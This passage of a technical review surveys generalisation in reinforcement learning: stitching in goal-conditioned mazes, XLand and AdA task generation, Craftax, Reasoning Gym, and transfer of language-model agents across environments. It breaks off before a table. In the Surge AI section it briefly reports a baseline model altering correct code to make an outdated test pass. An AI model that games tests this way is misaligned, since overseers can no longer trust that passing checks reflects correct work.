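This produces "in state 2, go up to reach state 4", which is the example that was missing. Ghugare and colleagues replaced the goal in half of the training examples. The change takes about five lines of code. It improved both imitation methods in five of the six mazes. It also helped RvS in all four tasks where the agent saw only images, and the Decision Transformer in three of them. Across the ten environments, it improved results by up to 2.5 times.

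That figure is the largest relative gain, and some of the starting scores were low. When Lei and colleagues repeated the comparison, most success rates in the large ant maze remained close to zero, and the augmented Decision Transformer often tried to go through walls. One likely reason is that the method groups states by straight-line distance, so it can treat two points on opposite sides of a wall as neighbours.

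Lei and colleagues' own method, which gives the imitation policy an estimate of how likely it is to reach the goal, did better than augmentation in all three point mazes. But the estimate comes from a network trained on goals from the same recording, so none of its training examples directly shows that state 2 can lead to state 4. Any stitching seems to depend on how that network generalises.

### Stitching in OGBench's mazes

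Each of OGBench's short recordings covers at most four cells of a maze, and an agent may have to combine up to eight recordings. The table shows success rates in percent for some of the smaller mazes. GCBC imitates the actions that led to past outcomes, CRL uses Monte Carlo learning, and the other three methods use temporal-difference learning.

| Maze | Recordings | GCBC | CRL | GCIQL | GCIVL | HIQL |
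|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, ant | Long | 29 | 95 | 71 | 72 | 96 |
| Medium, ant | Short | 45 | 53 | 29 | 44 | 94 |
| Large, ant | Long | 24 | 83 | 34 | 16 | 91 |
| Large, ant | Short | 3 | 11 | 7 | 18 | 67 |
| Medium, humanoid | Long | 8 | 60 | 27 | 24 | 89 |
| Medium, humanoid | Short | 29 | 36 | 12 | 12 | 88 |

CRL lost most of its success in the large ant maze, as the five-state example would suggest, but so did GCIQL, so temporal-difference learning doesn't guarantee stitching. The policy must also be able to use the value passed between recordings. HIQL learns the same kind of value function as GCIVL but uses it to choose subgoals, and it did far better in all three mazes.

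The imitation method did better with short recordings in both medium mazes, which the theory doesn't predict. Short recordings also have an advantage, because distant training goals can make imitation less accurate. That advantage could outweigh the missing combinations when an agent needs to combine only a few pieces.

Newer methods lose less when the recordings are short. In *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), HIQL's success falls by 37% on average, while the paper's own method, LAVL, loses only 1%. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a planner that generates subgoals, but HIQL still did better in some of the ant and humanoid mazes. The paper suggests this is because temporal-difference learning can pass information about goals between recordings.

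### A test with boxes instead of mazes

In a robot maze, an agent may fail because it walks badly, even if it knows the route. Bortkiewicz and colleagues avoided this problem with a simple grid in which an agent picks up boxes and puts them down on target cells. There are no walls, and the agent can undo every move. The number of possible box arrangements still grows quickly, from 560 with three boxes on a four-by-four grid to more than a million with eight boxes on a five-by-five grid.

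They distinguish two forms of stitching. In exact stitching, the training data contains a route from the start to some waypoint and another from that same waypoint to the goal. In generalised stitching, no single waypoint connects the two parts, so the agent has to bridge a gap between similar states. They designed a task for each:

- In Quarters, which tests exact stitching, the agent learns to move all the boxes from one quarter of the grid to an adjacent quarter. In the test, it has to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter.
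- In Few-to-Many, which they use to test generalised stitching, some of the boxes are already on their targets at the start of each training episode. In the test, none are, so the agent has to move more boxes than in training.

The agents gathered their own data, 500 million steps in total. With one box in Quarters, DQN was almost perfect in both training and testing. Two Monte Carlo methods, CRL and a version of C-learning, did much worse in the test than in training. DQN's test score fell steadily as the researchers added boxes, reaching 0% with four.

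The Monte Carlo methods did much better in Few-to-Many. In one version, one of the three boxes began each training episode on its target. DQN had almost no gap between training and testing, and the gaps were fairly small for CRL and for both the Monte Carlo and temporal-difference versions of C-learning. A Monte Carlo version of DQN was the exception and performed poorly, probably because it explored too little. CRL also did well when tested on moving four boxes after having to move only three in training. The gaps grew when more boxes started on their targets.

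### Closed and open tests

Bortkiewicz and colleagues explain part of this pattern by the states an agent visits during the test. They call a test closed if the agent can solve it by visiting only states that occurred in training, and open if a typical efficient solution is likely to pass through new states. An agent can fail an open test because it can't combine what it has learned, or because it doesn't know how to act in an unfamiliar state.

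Quarters is an open test when there are several boxes. The agent could move all of them to an adjacent quarter and then to the final one, which would keep it in familiar states. But if it carries one box to the diagonal quarter while the others are still in the first, the boxes end up in an arrangement it never saw in training. The researchers saw more failures of this kind as they added boxes, so DQN's 0% success rate with four boxes doesn't show that DQN can't stitch.

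Few-to-Many is a closed test. The targets are part of the goal, not the state, so the agent has seen every arrangement of boxes before. The two tasks therefore differ in more than the form of stitching, and we can't conclude from them that exact stitching is harder than generalised stitching.

Few-to-Many may not require generalised stitching. Suppose the boxes start in cells A, B and C and have to reach X, Y and Z. In one training episode, the targets could be A, Y and Z, so the agent would leave the first box in place and move the other two. In another, it could pass through the arrangement A, Y, Z on its way to X, Y, Z. The two episodes then share a waypoint, so joining them is exact stitching by the researchers' definition.

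The training data could also have included the test pairs, as in D4RL. While exploring, an agent may move a box that is already on its target. CRL treats later states in an episode as goals, so if an agent happened to move all three boxes, the episode would be a complete example of the test task. Counting such episodes would show how much of the Monte Carlo methods' success comes from stitching.

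The one-box version of Quarters is easier to interpret because a single box can't form an unfamiliar arrangement. The difference between DQN and the Monte Carlo methods in this version is therefore good evidence that temporal-difference learning helps with stitching.

### Larger networks

Bortkiewicz and colleagues also tried a larger critic, replacing its two layers of 256 units with eight layers of 1,024. In the three-box Few-to-Many task, this narrowed the gap between training and test performance for both Monte Carlo and temporal-difference methods, whereas a quasimetric network made CRL worse. They concluded in 2025 that the critic's size matters more than the choice between the two kinds of learning. A later version of the study, *Is Temporal-Difference Learning the Only Path to Stitching in RL?*, says more cautiously that the two methods differ less as networks grow. The experiment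 used the closed task, so it doesn't show that a larger critic would prevent the failures in Quarters.

Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, found a similar benefit with a simulated ant. They trained CRL in a U-shaped maze on starts and goals at most 3 units apart, then tested it on goals farther away. With 4 layers, the ant reached only the easiest goal, 4 units from the start. With 16 layers it had moderate success, and with 64 it sometimes reached the hardest goal. In a related maze, the 4-layer network's learned values seemed to follow straight-line distance, even through a wall, while the 64-layer network's values followed the corridor.

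Larger networks may help partly because they collect better data. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same experience, gathered by a third network. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the third network was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow and explored poorly. Depth also brought little benefit when CRL learned from OGBench's fixed recordings, where 4-layer networks often had the highest success rate. Ghugare and colleagues similarly found that extra layers didn't help the Decision Transformer, which also learned from fixed recordings and could not collect the missing combinations.

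## Does training on a great many tasks close the gap?

If an agent's training levels never contain the situation it needs to learn from, exploring more widely or using a larger network won't help. One way to supply such situations is to generate a huge variety of tasks, in the hope that any new task will resemble one from training. Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent much, so researchers usually add an automatic way of choosing tasks near the limit of the agent's ability.

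### How a program chooses the next task

Many selection methods try to estimate regret, the difference between the best possible return on a task and the agent's own return:

regret(π, c) = R*(c) − R(π, c)

Regret is zero for a task the agent has mastered. It is also zero for a task in which nobody can earn any reward. The best possible return is usually unknown, so programs estimate regret from other signals. Prioritized Level Replay, which *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses, can score a level by the errors in the agent's value estimates:

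δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the return the agent expects from state s, r is the reward for one step and s′ is the next state. Large errors suggest that the agent still has something to learn in that level. The program stores earlier levels and replays those with high or outdated scores, while continuing to try new ones.

The choice of tasks can determine whether an agent learns at all. In *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026), an agent trained only on the hardest of a series of grid worlds never succeeded in it. Agents that first practised on easier worlds succeeded every time, except one trained on only the two hardest. But these agents also trained on the hardest world, so the result doesn't show whether they could generalise to a new task.

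### XLand's worlds, games and goals

DeepMind applied this strategy on a large scale in XLand, a simulated 3D playground that Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, describe. Each task has three parts:

- The world is an arrangement of floors, ramps, movable objects and players. A program can build more than 10¹⁶ different landscapes on a grid of nine by nine tiles.
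- The game gives each player a goal, made up of simple relations such as "the purple sphere is near the yellow pyramid" or "I can see my opponent". Combining about 200 relations with "and", "or" and "not" gives more than 10¹⁸ goals.
- The other players follow policies of their own, which range from standing still to the policies of previously trained agents.

The agent receives its own goal and a first-person view of the world. Over 900 steps, it earns one point for each step in which its goal is satisfied, but it has to judge from what it sees when that happens.

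Before the agent trained on a task, the researchers' program ran both the agent and a random policy on it ten times. It accepted the task only if the agent rarely scored highly but usually beat the random policy, and the random policy did badly. The exact thresholds changed during training. Without this filter, the agent's 10th-percentile score, which it matches or exceeds on 90% of test tasks, was about 65% lower.

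The test set paired 1,678 combinations of world and game with seven sets of co-players, for 11,746 tasks. The researchers made sure that no training task duplicated a test task, but they generated both in much the same way. The final agent scored in every test task that a person could solve, though one point out of 900 was enough to count. Its median score was 112%, where 100% is the best score that a mixture of trained agents could achieve, not a perfect score.

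### Where the XLand agent succeeded and failed

The researchers' 42 handwritten tasks are a better test of whether the agent can go beyond its training. Many contain challenges that the generator would produce very rarely or never. The table shows how the final agent did on some of them.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | Bring the opponent's cube back to its own base | Usually found its way back with the cube |
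| Hide and seek | Stay out of sight, or keep the other player in sight | Used a platform to hide, and followed closely as seeker |
| King of the hill | Be the only player on top of a hill | Usually reached the top and pushed the opponent away |
| Stop rolling | Keep a ball from reaching the bottom of a slope without holding it | Often trapped the ball against a wall |
| One missing ramp | Reach a higher floor that has no ramp | Made a ramp from a loose slab in one recorded example |
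| Several missing ramps | Build a series of ramps | Failed |
| Gap | Build a ramp across a chasm | Fell in and could not get out |
| Following | Lead a player who follows it to a particular floor | Failed |

The agent probably fails at the chasm because the generator never produced a training world with a place that players couldn't escape. The agent therefore never had a reason to avoid such places, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that it acts as if it cannot get trapped.

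The agent did succeed in a situation that its training could not have produced, a world with no ramp to the upper floor. Training worlds always gave access to the higher floors. Without a ramp, the agent threw objects around until a slab happened to land against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up. This trial and error wasn't enough when the agent had to build several ramps.

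Training on many tasks also made new ones easier to learn. On a selection of the hand-written tasks, the agent earned 39% of the 900 points without further practice and 77% after 30 minutes of training on each task. An untrained agent given the same 30 minutes per task earned 9% of the points and usually scored nothing. The extra practice taught the trained agent to lead the other player in an easy version of the following task.

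In another experiment, the researchers changed the agent's goal mid-episode, which had never happened in training. They used 500 test tasks, each with a single relation as its goal. The agent pursued one goal for 450 steps, then received another and had the usual 900 steps to satisfy it. It scored almost the same as when the researchers cleared its memory at the change. This is good evidence that the agent responds to its current goal instead of continuing with an old plan. The experiment doesn't show how the agent would handle an unfamiliar kind of goal, since both goals came from the usual generator.

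### Billions of tasks and changing rules

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team extended XLand in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). The new version can also change how objects behave. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might be replaced by a purple cube when they come close together. Some of these rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment. The agent, called AdA, gets several attempts at a task and remembers the earlier ones, but its network doesn't change between attempts.

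The team compared a pool of 200 million training tasks with one of 25 billion. Agents trained on the larger pool had higher test scores, especially on the tasks where agents did worst, and the benefit was greater for a larger network. Even 200 million tasks were apparently few enough for a large network to overfit. That figure overstates the variety, though, because the smaller pool combined only 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games.

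AdA was tested on 1,000 tasks from the training distribution and on hand-written ones. On 30 hand-written single-player tasks, it improved over repeated attempts about as quickly as people did. But it failed on a few that people could solve, including one that requires using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand.

A large generated test set can easily miss a weakness of this kind. Suppose a situation occurs in one of every 10,000 generated tasks. A random test set of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of not containing it. If every task counts equally, always failing in that situation lowers an agent's expected success rate by only 0.01 percentage points.

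More recently, researchers have looked for richer sources of tasks. *Imagined Autocurricula* replaces the hand-built generator with a world model, a neural network trained to predict how an environment responds to actions. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) have a language model write new versions of a game's code as the agent improves. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) uses image-interpreting models to inspect what agents have learned. However, according to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), automatic methods have mostly worked in small environments, where random generation often produces a useful level. Larger environments need a generator that learns what to produce, but learned generators have generally worked less well than replaying good random levels.

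### What a score in a new Craftax world measures

Craftax is a survival game in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights its way down a dungeon. It extends an earlier game, Crafter, and runs much faster than Crafter does. It also generates a new world for every episode. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) gives the usual argument for this design, which is that the agent has to generalise because it can't memorise one map.

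Training on many maps can teach an agent to play on new ones. When *The Craftax Benchmark* was published, no method had earned any of the achievements in the two hardest categories within a billion steps. *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, September 2026) reported that a PPO agent with memory had earned 71% of the maximum return after 20 billion steps. An agent could hardly get that far by repeating a fixed sequence of moves, because each world puts the materials and enemies in different places.

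But the design can't reveal a generalisation gap. If p is the generator's distribution of worlds, then for any finished policy π

training return = E[R(π, c)] = test return, with c drawn from p in both cases

The expected gap is therefore zero, as it is when the training and test tasks are the same. But almost every Craftax world is new to the agent, so the score does measure performance in unseen worlds from the same generator.

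A low score in Craftax therefore reflects a failure to learn rather than to generalise. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026), agents trained for a billion steps in a simpler version of the game made a wooden pickaxe in 100% of attempts and a stone one in 91%, but never made an iron one. Their training worlds were as new to them as the test worlds, so unfamiliar maps can't explain the difference in success.

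A Craftax score doesn't measure how well an agent handles changes to features that all the worlds share. The recipes for tools are always the same, for instance, so a policy can depend on them completely. We would need to change a recipe to find out whether an agent could adapt. The agent may also be tested on goals it saw in training. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) trains agents on a set of Craftax tasks that differ only in their goals, and one of its two experiments scores the agents on those same goals in new worlds.

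The same question applies to general-purpose models that play games. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four agents based on Google's Gemini 4 model into a randomly generated Minecraft world. The agents wrote 2,783 programs to control their players and defeated the game's final boss in just over 27 hours, though they died 605 times. Their only Minecraft-specific tool was a standard programming library for the game. This is a remarkable result for agents that weren't built for Minecraft. But the model's training text probably included a great deal about the game, so the agents would already have known the rules even though they hadn't seen that particular world.

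### Reasoning problems without limit

In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to language models. Their library contains more than 100 programs that generate problems in areas such as algebra, logic and games, and check the answers automatically. The programs can produce practically unlimited problems of adjustable difficulty. The researchers used these problems to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, by reinforcement learning.

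They first trained the model on several types of problem from one category and tested it on another type from that category. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 16.7% in algebra, from 52.3% to 59.7% in algorithms and from 89.7% to 96.0% in arithmetic. The gains were smaller in cognition, from 40.3% to 42.3%, and in games, from 0% to 3.3%. Each test used 50 problems and three runs, so the gain in games is about five correct answers in 150 attempts.

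They then trained on one category and tested on others. The table shows accuracy in percent, with a dash for combinations they didn't report.

| Test category | Before training | Trained on algebra | Trained on algorithms | Trained on logic | Trained on games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | – | 52.9 | – | 45.6 |
| Algorithms | 13.5 | 20.7 | – | 16.4 | – |
| ARC (visual puzzles as text) | 6.5 | 4.2 | – | – | 4.3 |
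| Arithmetic | 29.6 | 46.1 | 45.2 | – | – |
| Cognition | 11.6 | – | – | 24.9 | 24.7 |
| Games | 8.4 | 9.2 | – | 7.6 | – |
| Geometry | 0.8 | – | 23.2 | – | 6.8 |
| Graphs | 19.8 | – | – | 28.9 | 22.5 |

Most combinations improved, some by a lot, which is hard to explain if the model had learned only the particulars of its training problems. But part of the gain may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. The model also earned reward for presenting its answers in the required format, which it learned to do early in training. If the checking programs had rejected some correct answers because of their format, better formatting alone would raise accuracy in every category. Training a model only on the format would show how large this effect is.

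Qwen and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, another small model, were trained on the library's algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems and tested on two established mathematics tests from outside it. Qwen's score on MATH rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, while Llama's rose only from 45.1% to 46.2%. Both models gained 0.5 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but this is less than half the standard error of either score, so the only clear improvement was Qwen's on MATH.

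More varied training can also help models that write code. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained on 20,000 artificial problems of four types did better on separate mathematics tests than one trained on 25,000 real programming problems. The training sets also differed in where their problems came from, so variety may not fully explain the result.

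Generated problems are also only as hard as the generating program's settings make them. OpenAI's o3-mini lost more than 70% of its accuracy on Reasoning Gym's code problems when Stojanovski and colleagues switched from easy to hard settings. A high score on new problems may therefore be a poor predictor of performance on harder problems from the same program.

### Covering a distribution and extending beyond it

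Training on more tasks can help in two ways. It can cover more of the distribution that the task generator produces, or it can help an agent extend its skills to tasks that the generator would never produce. The evidence for better coverage is strong, because test scores rose with the number of levels in CoinRun and with the number of tasks in XLand. Whether agents also extend their skills beyond the generator's tasks is less clear, as the evidence is mixed and depends on which features vary in training.

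Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, studied this with simulated robots that pick up household objects. They took a policy already trained on a large collection of robot data and trained it further on 1 to 144 tasks, each a combination of an object and a scene. After training on a single task, the policy got worse at picking up new objects. With enough tasks, their best method raised success by up to 58 percentage points in new scenes and 39 points with new objects.

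The kind of variety mattered as well as the amount. When the researchers added scenes but kept the same object, the policy improved in new scenes but hardly did better than the original policy with new objects, even after training in 16 scenes. When they added objects, each in one scene, the policy improved with both new scenes and new objects. New objects often require a different grip, whereas new scenes mainly look different.

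Transfer also depended on how similar the new object was to those in training. One method left the policy unchanged and used a learned value estimate to choose among its suggested actions. This method's success with wine bottles rose from 24% to 44% when the training set grew from 64 to 144 tasks and began to include bottle-like objects such as soap dispensers. The method with the best overall results updated the policy, and its success with wine bottles rose only from 9% to 12%, well below the original policy's. In LIBERO, a second collection of robot tasks that differ more from one another, the researchers found forgetting and no comparable gains on unseen tasks.

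Hand-made test tasks can provide evidence that an agent's ability extends beyond generated tasks, but only if the two kinds of task differ meaningfully. In *Continuous World Coverage Path Planning for Fixed-Wing UAVs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a drone-control agent trained on generated maps also did well on maps with hand-drawn no-fly zones. But the target areas still came from the generator, and hand-drawn maps may not be very different from generated ones.

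Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* that researchers should vary the rules of the environment, not just its goals and starting situations. They count an environment as new only if it behaves differently for the agent, for example by offering other actions or responding differently to the same ones. AdA's training partly meets this standard because its rules for combining objects vary. But those rules all have the same form, and AdA still failed when it had to use an object as a tool. Varying the rules lets an agent practise a wider range of tasks, but only those the generator can produce.

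## Do language-model agents transfer to environments they were not trained in?

Unlike an agent that learns an arcade game from scratch, a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, so it may cope fairly well with a shopping website or a simulated kitchen before any reinforcement learning there. Training it in the kitchen may teach it something useful for shopping, but it may also damage an ability it already had.

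### How a language model becomes an agent

In a text-based environment such as WebShop, a simulated online shop, the language model is the policy. It receives a product request and a description of the current page, then usually writes some reasoning followed by an action, such as a search or a click. The environment returns the next page, and this continues until the model buys something or runs out of turns. The reward is often 1 for success and 0 for failure, given at the end of the episode.

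A common training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that doesn't need a critic. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's return with the average for the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the return of attempt i, and std(r) is the standard deviation of the returns in the group. Training makes the actions in attempts with positive A more likely and those in attempts with negative A less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, A is 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. If all eight fail, their returns are the same and the model learns nothing from them. Researchers therefore often begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers or action sequences until it succeeds at least occasionally.

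Because the model has some ability from the start, we need to compare its performance in a new environment before and after training:

transfer = R(after, new environment) − R(before, new environment)

Transfer can be negative, which means the model has forgotten something. It can also be positive despite a large generalisation gap, if the model improves a lot in its training environment and a little elsewhere.

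Reinforcement learning may do less damage to a model's earlier abilities than imitation does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that when models learned a new task equally well by either method, those trained with reinforcement learning kept their earlier abilities much better. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from their starting values. Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the model's original behaviour because it reinforces answers the model already gives some of the time, whereas imitation can pull the model towards answers it would never have given.

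### Training in one environment out of four

Even so, reinforcement learning can cause forgetting. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, in one of four environments and tested it in the others. The environments were WebShop; the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban; SciWorld, a simulated laboratory; and ALFWorld, where the agent does household tasks by typing commands such as "open fridge".

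The original model almost never succeeded at shopping or laboratory tasks, so the researchers prepared two starting checkpoints. They trained one briefly with reinforcement learning in WebShop. They trained the other to imitate expert demonstrations of laboratory tasks and the model's own attempts at household tasks and shopping. The table shows success rates in percent for this second checkpoint, which had some success in all four environments. The researchers repeated each training run three times.

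| Training environment | Household tasks | Shopping | Box puzzles | Laboratory tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| Household tasks | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Shopping | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Box puzzles | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| Laboratory tasks | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Training on household tasks raised an agent's success on them by 60.6 points but lowered it by 7.8 points in shopping, 4.3 in box puzzles and 8.0 in laboratory tasks. The laboratory loss was nearly half the starting score, even though those tasks involve similar handling of objects. All twelve scores outside the training environments fell. These results are not independent, because the three scores in each test environment share a starting score, but the pattern is hard to explain by chance alone.

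### Which training environments did the least harm

Liu and colleagues looked for properties that might explain why some training environments did more harm than others. They measured state richness, the amount of information the agent has to process, by the average number of characters in a state, and planning complexity by the average number of steps per attempt. The last column below averages the changes in the three other environments.

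| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Gain in the same environment | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tasks | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Box puzzles | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| Shopping | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| Household tasks | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Training in the two environments with both long states and long attempts did the least harm to performance in other environments. Liu and colleagues suggest that long states teach an agent to pick out what matters, while long attempts make it practise planning. But they acknowledge that four environments are too few to separate these effects from others. The planning measure is also doubtful, because it counts every failed attempt as 50 steps. It ranks the four environments in exactly the order of their starting success rates, from lowest to highest, so it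 may mostly reflect how often the agent failed.

Agents seem to forget more when they learn more, which is a simpler explanation for the results in the table but not a complete one. Training for longer on the box puzzles, until the gain there reached 68.4 points, raised the average loss elsewhere from 3.7 to 4.7 points, which was still less than after household training. Longer training on laboratory tasks raised the loss from 2.2 to 4.0 points.

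The researchers also tested state richness directly by adding irrelevant text, such as a mention in a household task that the wall is blue, to the states in about half of the training episodes. From the second checkpoint, seven of nine scores in other environments improved, one stayed the same and one fell by 0.2 points. The largest improvement was in household tasks after shopping training, from 17.0% to 25.8%, which is above the starting score. The other eight scores stayed below their starting values, so the extra text reduced forgetting but did not generally produce positive transfer.

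This is better evidence than the comparison of four environments because the task didn't change. It is also consistent with CoinRun, where covering parts of the screen with random rectangles helped. However, one of the paper's examples adds a page from the shopping environment to a household task, which would give the agent some exposure to an environment that is supposed to be new.

### Warm-up and written reasoning

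The two checkpoints also show how SFT before reinforcement learning affects what the agent later forgets. After training on box puzzles, shopping success fell from 34.4% to 15.0% for the first checkpoint but only from 38.3% to 34.0% for the second, whose SFT had included shopping. The second checkpoint's SFT had not included box puzzles, and its success on them fell from 14.1% to 9.8% after training on household tasks, while the first checkpoint's rose from 12.5% to 14.0%. SFT can apparently protect the abilities it covers while leaving others more likely to decline.

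Liu and colleagues also trained agents to act without writing out their reasoning, which could severely reduce transfer. After household training, an agent that reasoned succeeded in 30.5% of shopping tasks, compared with 1.0% for one that did not. This gap would be hard to predict from success on household tasks, which training from the first checkpoint raised by 51.2 points without reasoning and 47.2 points with it.

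The size of the overall effect is less clear, because the paper reports relative losses of more than 200%, which are impossible for a success rate. Its success rates for the second checkpoint imply average relative losses of 30% after shopping training, 36% after box-puzzle training and 22% after laboratory training. Some of the percentages for the first checkpoint don't follow from its success rates either. Reasoning didn't help everywhere, since agents trained on shopping or laboratory tasks did slightly better at box puzzles without it.

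### Smaller losses and some gains

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* reports more favourable results for small models. Versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters were each trained in one of five environments, including ALFWorld and WebShop. Success in the training environment rose by 15 to 79 points, depending on the model and the environment. In the other environments it rose by an average of only 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger one, but 28 of the 40 individual scores went up.

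Household training raised the larger model's shopping success from 28.6% to 34.3%, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found. Differences in earlier training may explain this. The Qwen models had no previous training in these environments, so they could gain from general habits such as writing commands in a valid form. The Llama checkpoints had already been trained on shopping, so they had less to gain from such habits and more shopping skill to lose. But the studies also used different models and training settings, so this explanation remains a guess. Better formatting may also explain part of the transfer in Reasoning Gym.

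Transfer could be strong when two environments required similar skills. The larger model's success rate on shopping tasks rose to 47.1% after training in SearchQA, where an agent answers questions with a search engine. The model had learned to search for the important details instead of typing in the whole request.

Training in BabyAI, a grid world, cut the larger model's shopping success to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and the paper suggests that the agent came to depend on that list. That dependence can't be the full explanation, because the smaller model's shopping success rose from 15.3% to 28.4% after the same training.

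Training in several environments one after another caused little forgetting. When an agent trained on shopping was then trained in a crafting game, its shopping success rate fell only from 86.5% to 86.3%, and it did slightly better at crafting than an agent trained on crafting alone. Developers who know where they will deploy an agent can therefore include those environments in its training, but this doesn't solve the problem of environments they didn't foresee.

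### Office tasks that improved software work

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, report gains on five outside benchmarks. Their company, Surge AI, trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model with 122 billion parameters, of which about 10 billion are active at a time. The 363 training tasks involved spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web browsers and other office tools, but no software engineering. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 turns. The table shows success rates in percent.

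| Test | Kind of work | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 held-out training-type tasks | Office work | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks with many tools | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service with tools | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling software functions | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing and extending software | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Work at a command line | 44.9 | 47.7 |

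The 5.8-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro is the most interesting because the training tasks were so different. It amounts to about 42 of 731 tasks, more than we would expect from the choice of test tasks alone. Terminal-Bench 2 has only 89 tasks, so the gain there is two or three tasks.

Mehta and colleagues also compared how the model worked before and after training. On SWE-Bench Pro, the trained model ran a formal test of its code in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5% before training. It also added far fewer lines of code and reread the same information less often. These changes suggest the model had learned working habits useful beyond office tasks. In one example, the trained model rejected an outdated test that contradicted its instructions, while the original model changed correct code to satisfy the test.

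Some of the gain may come from the model giving up less often, which would raise its scores on many benchmarks even if it had not become better at planning. During training, attempts that met less than half of a task's criteria could still earn a reward of up to 0.40 for using tools and finishing normally. Mehta and colleagues didn't train a version without this reward, so we can't tell how much it contributed.

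The study has other weaknesses. It reports a single training run, so we don't know how much the results vary between runs. Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, and the study doesn't separate the effects of the two stages. The training tasks also shared some tools and tool descriptions with Toolathlon, the outside benchmark with the largest gain. Surge AI sells training data, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such data improves models in general. None of this makes the results wrong, but an independent replication would be much stronger evidence.

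### What could explain the opposite results

The two studies differ in almost every way that might affect transfer. Surge AI's model is about fifteen times as large as the Llama model and was much more capable before training. It practised many kinds of office work with various tools, whereas the Llama model trained in one environment with a small set of commands. The Surge AI model's test tasks also had more in common with its training, since most agents that use tools have to inspect files, recover from errors and check their work.

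The training methods also differed. Surge AI trained the model with LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable parameters to a frozen network, and chose it partly because earlier work had found that it causes less forgetting. Surge AI also made only one pass through the tasks during reinforcement learning. When Mehta and colleagues continued for a second and third pass, performance eventually got worse, which they attribute to overfitting. Some of the transfer might also come from imitating the demonstrations from Kimi K2.6, which may have taught useful habits.

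Model size alone is unlikely to be the explanation, because the small Qwen models gained slightly on average in unfamiliar environments. The variety of the training tasks is a plausible cause, as it was in XLand and with the robots that picked up household objects. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on a single category of office work and another copy on all 27 categories, with the same number of tasks and the same demonstrations.

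### What demonstrations and rewards each contribute

Two other projects from 2026 report results after SFT and again after reinforcement learning. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with 106 billion parameters to reproduce the results of research papers. SFT on attempts by Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised the agent's score on PaperBench, a test of this skill, from 38.6 to 55.9. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 62.6.

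On other benchmarks, reinforcement learning added much less. The number of solved tasks rose from 304 to 314 of 500 on SWE-bench Verified, from 7 to 8 of 48 on a difficult command-line test, and from 15 to 23 of 300 on a security test. All three gains could be due to chance. In machine-learning competitions where the agent submitted a valid result both before and after reinforcement learning, its result improved in eight and worsened in four. The paper doesn't report the scores on these benchmarks before the agent imitated Claude, so we can't tell how much the imitation training transferred to them.

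Reinforcement learning made the larger contribution in *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026). A Tencent team trained the same Qwen model that Surge AI used, but on 15,000 command-line tasks. The table shows the trained model's results on three sets of command-line tests. The first and third columns give the percentage of tasks solved, and the second gives the average reward, which includes credit for partial solutions.

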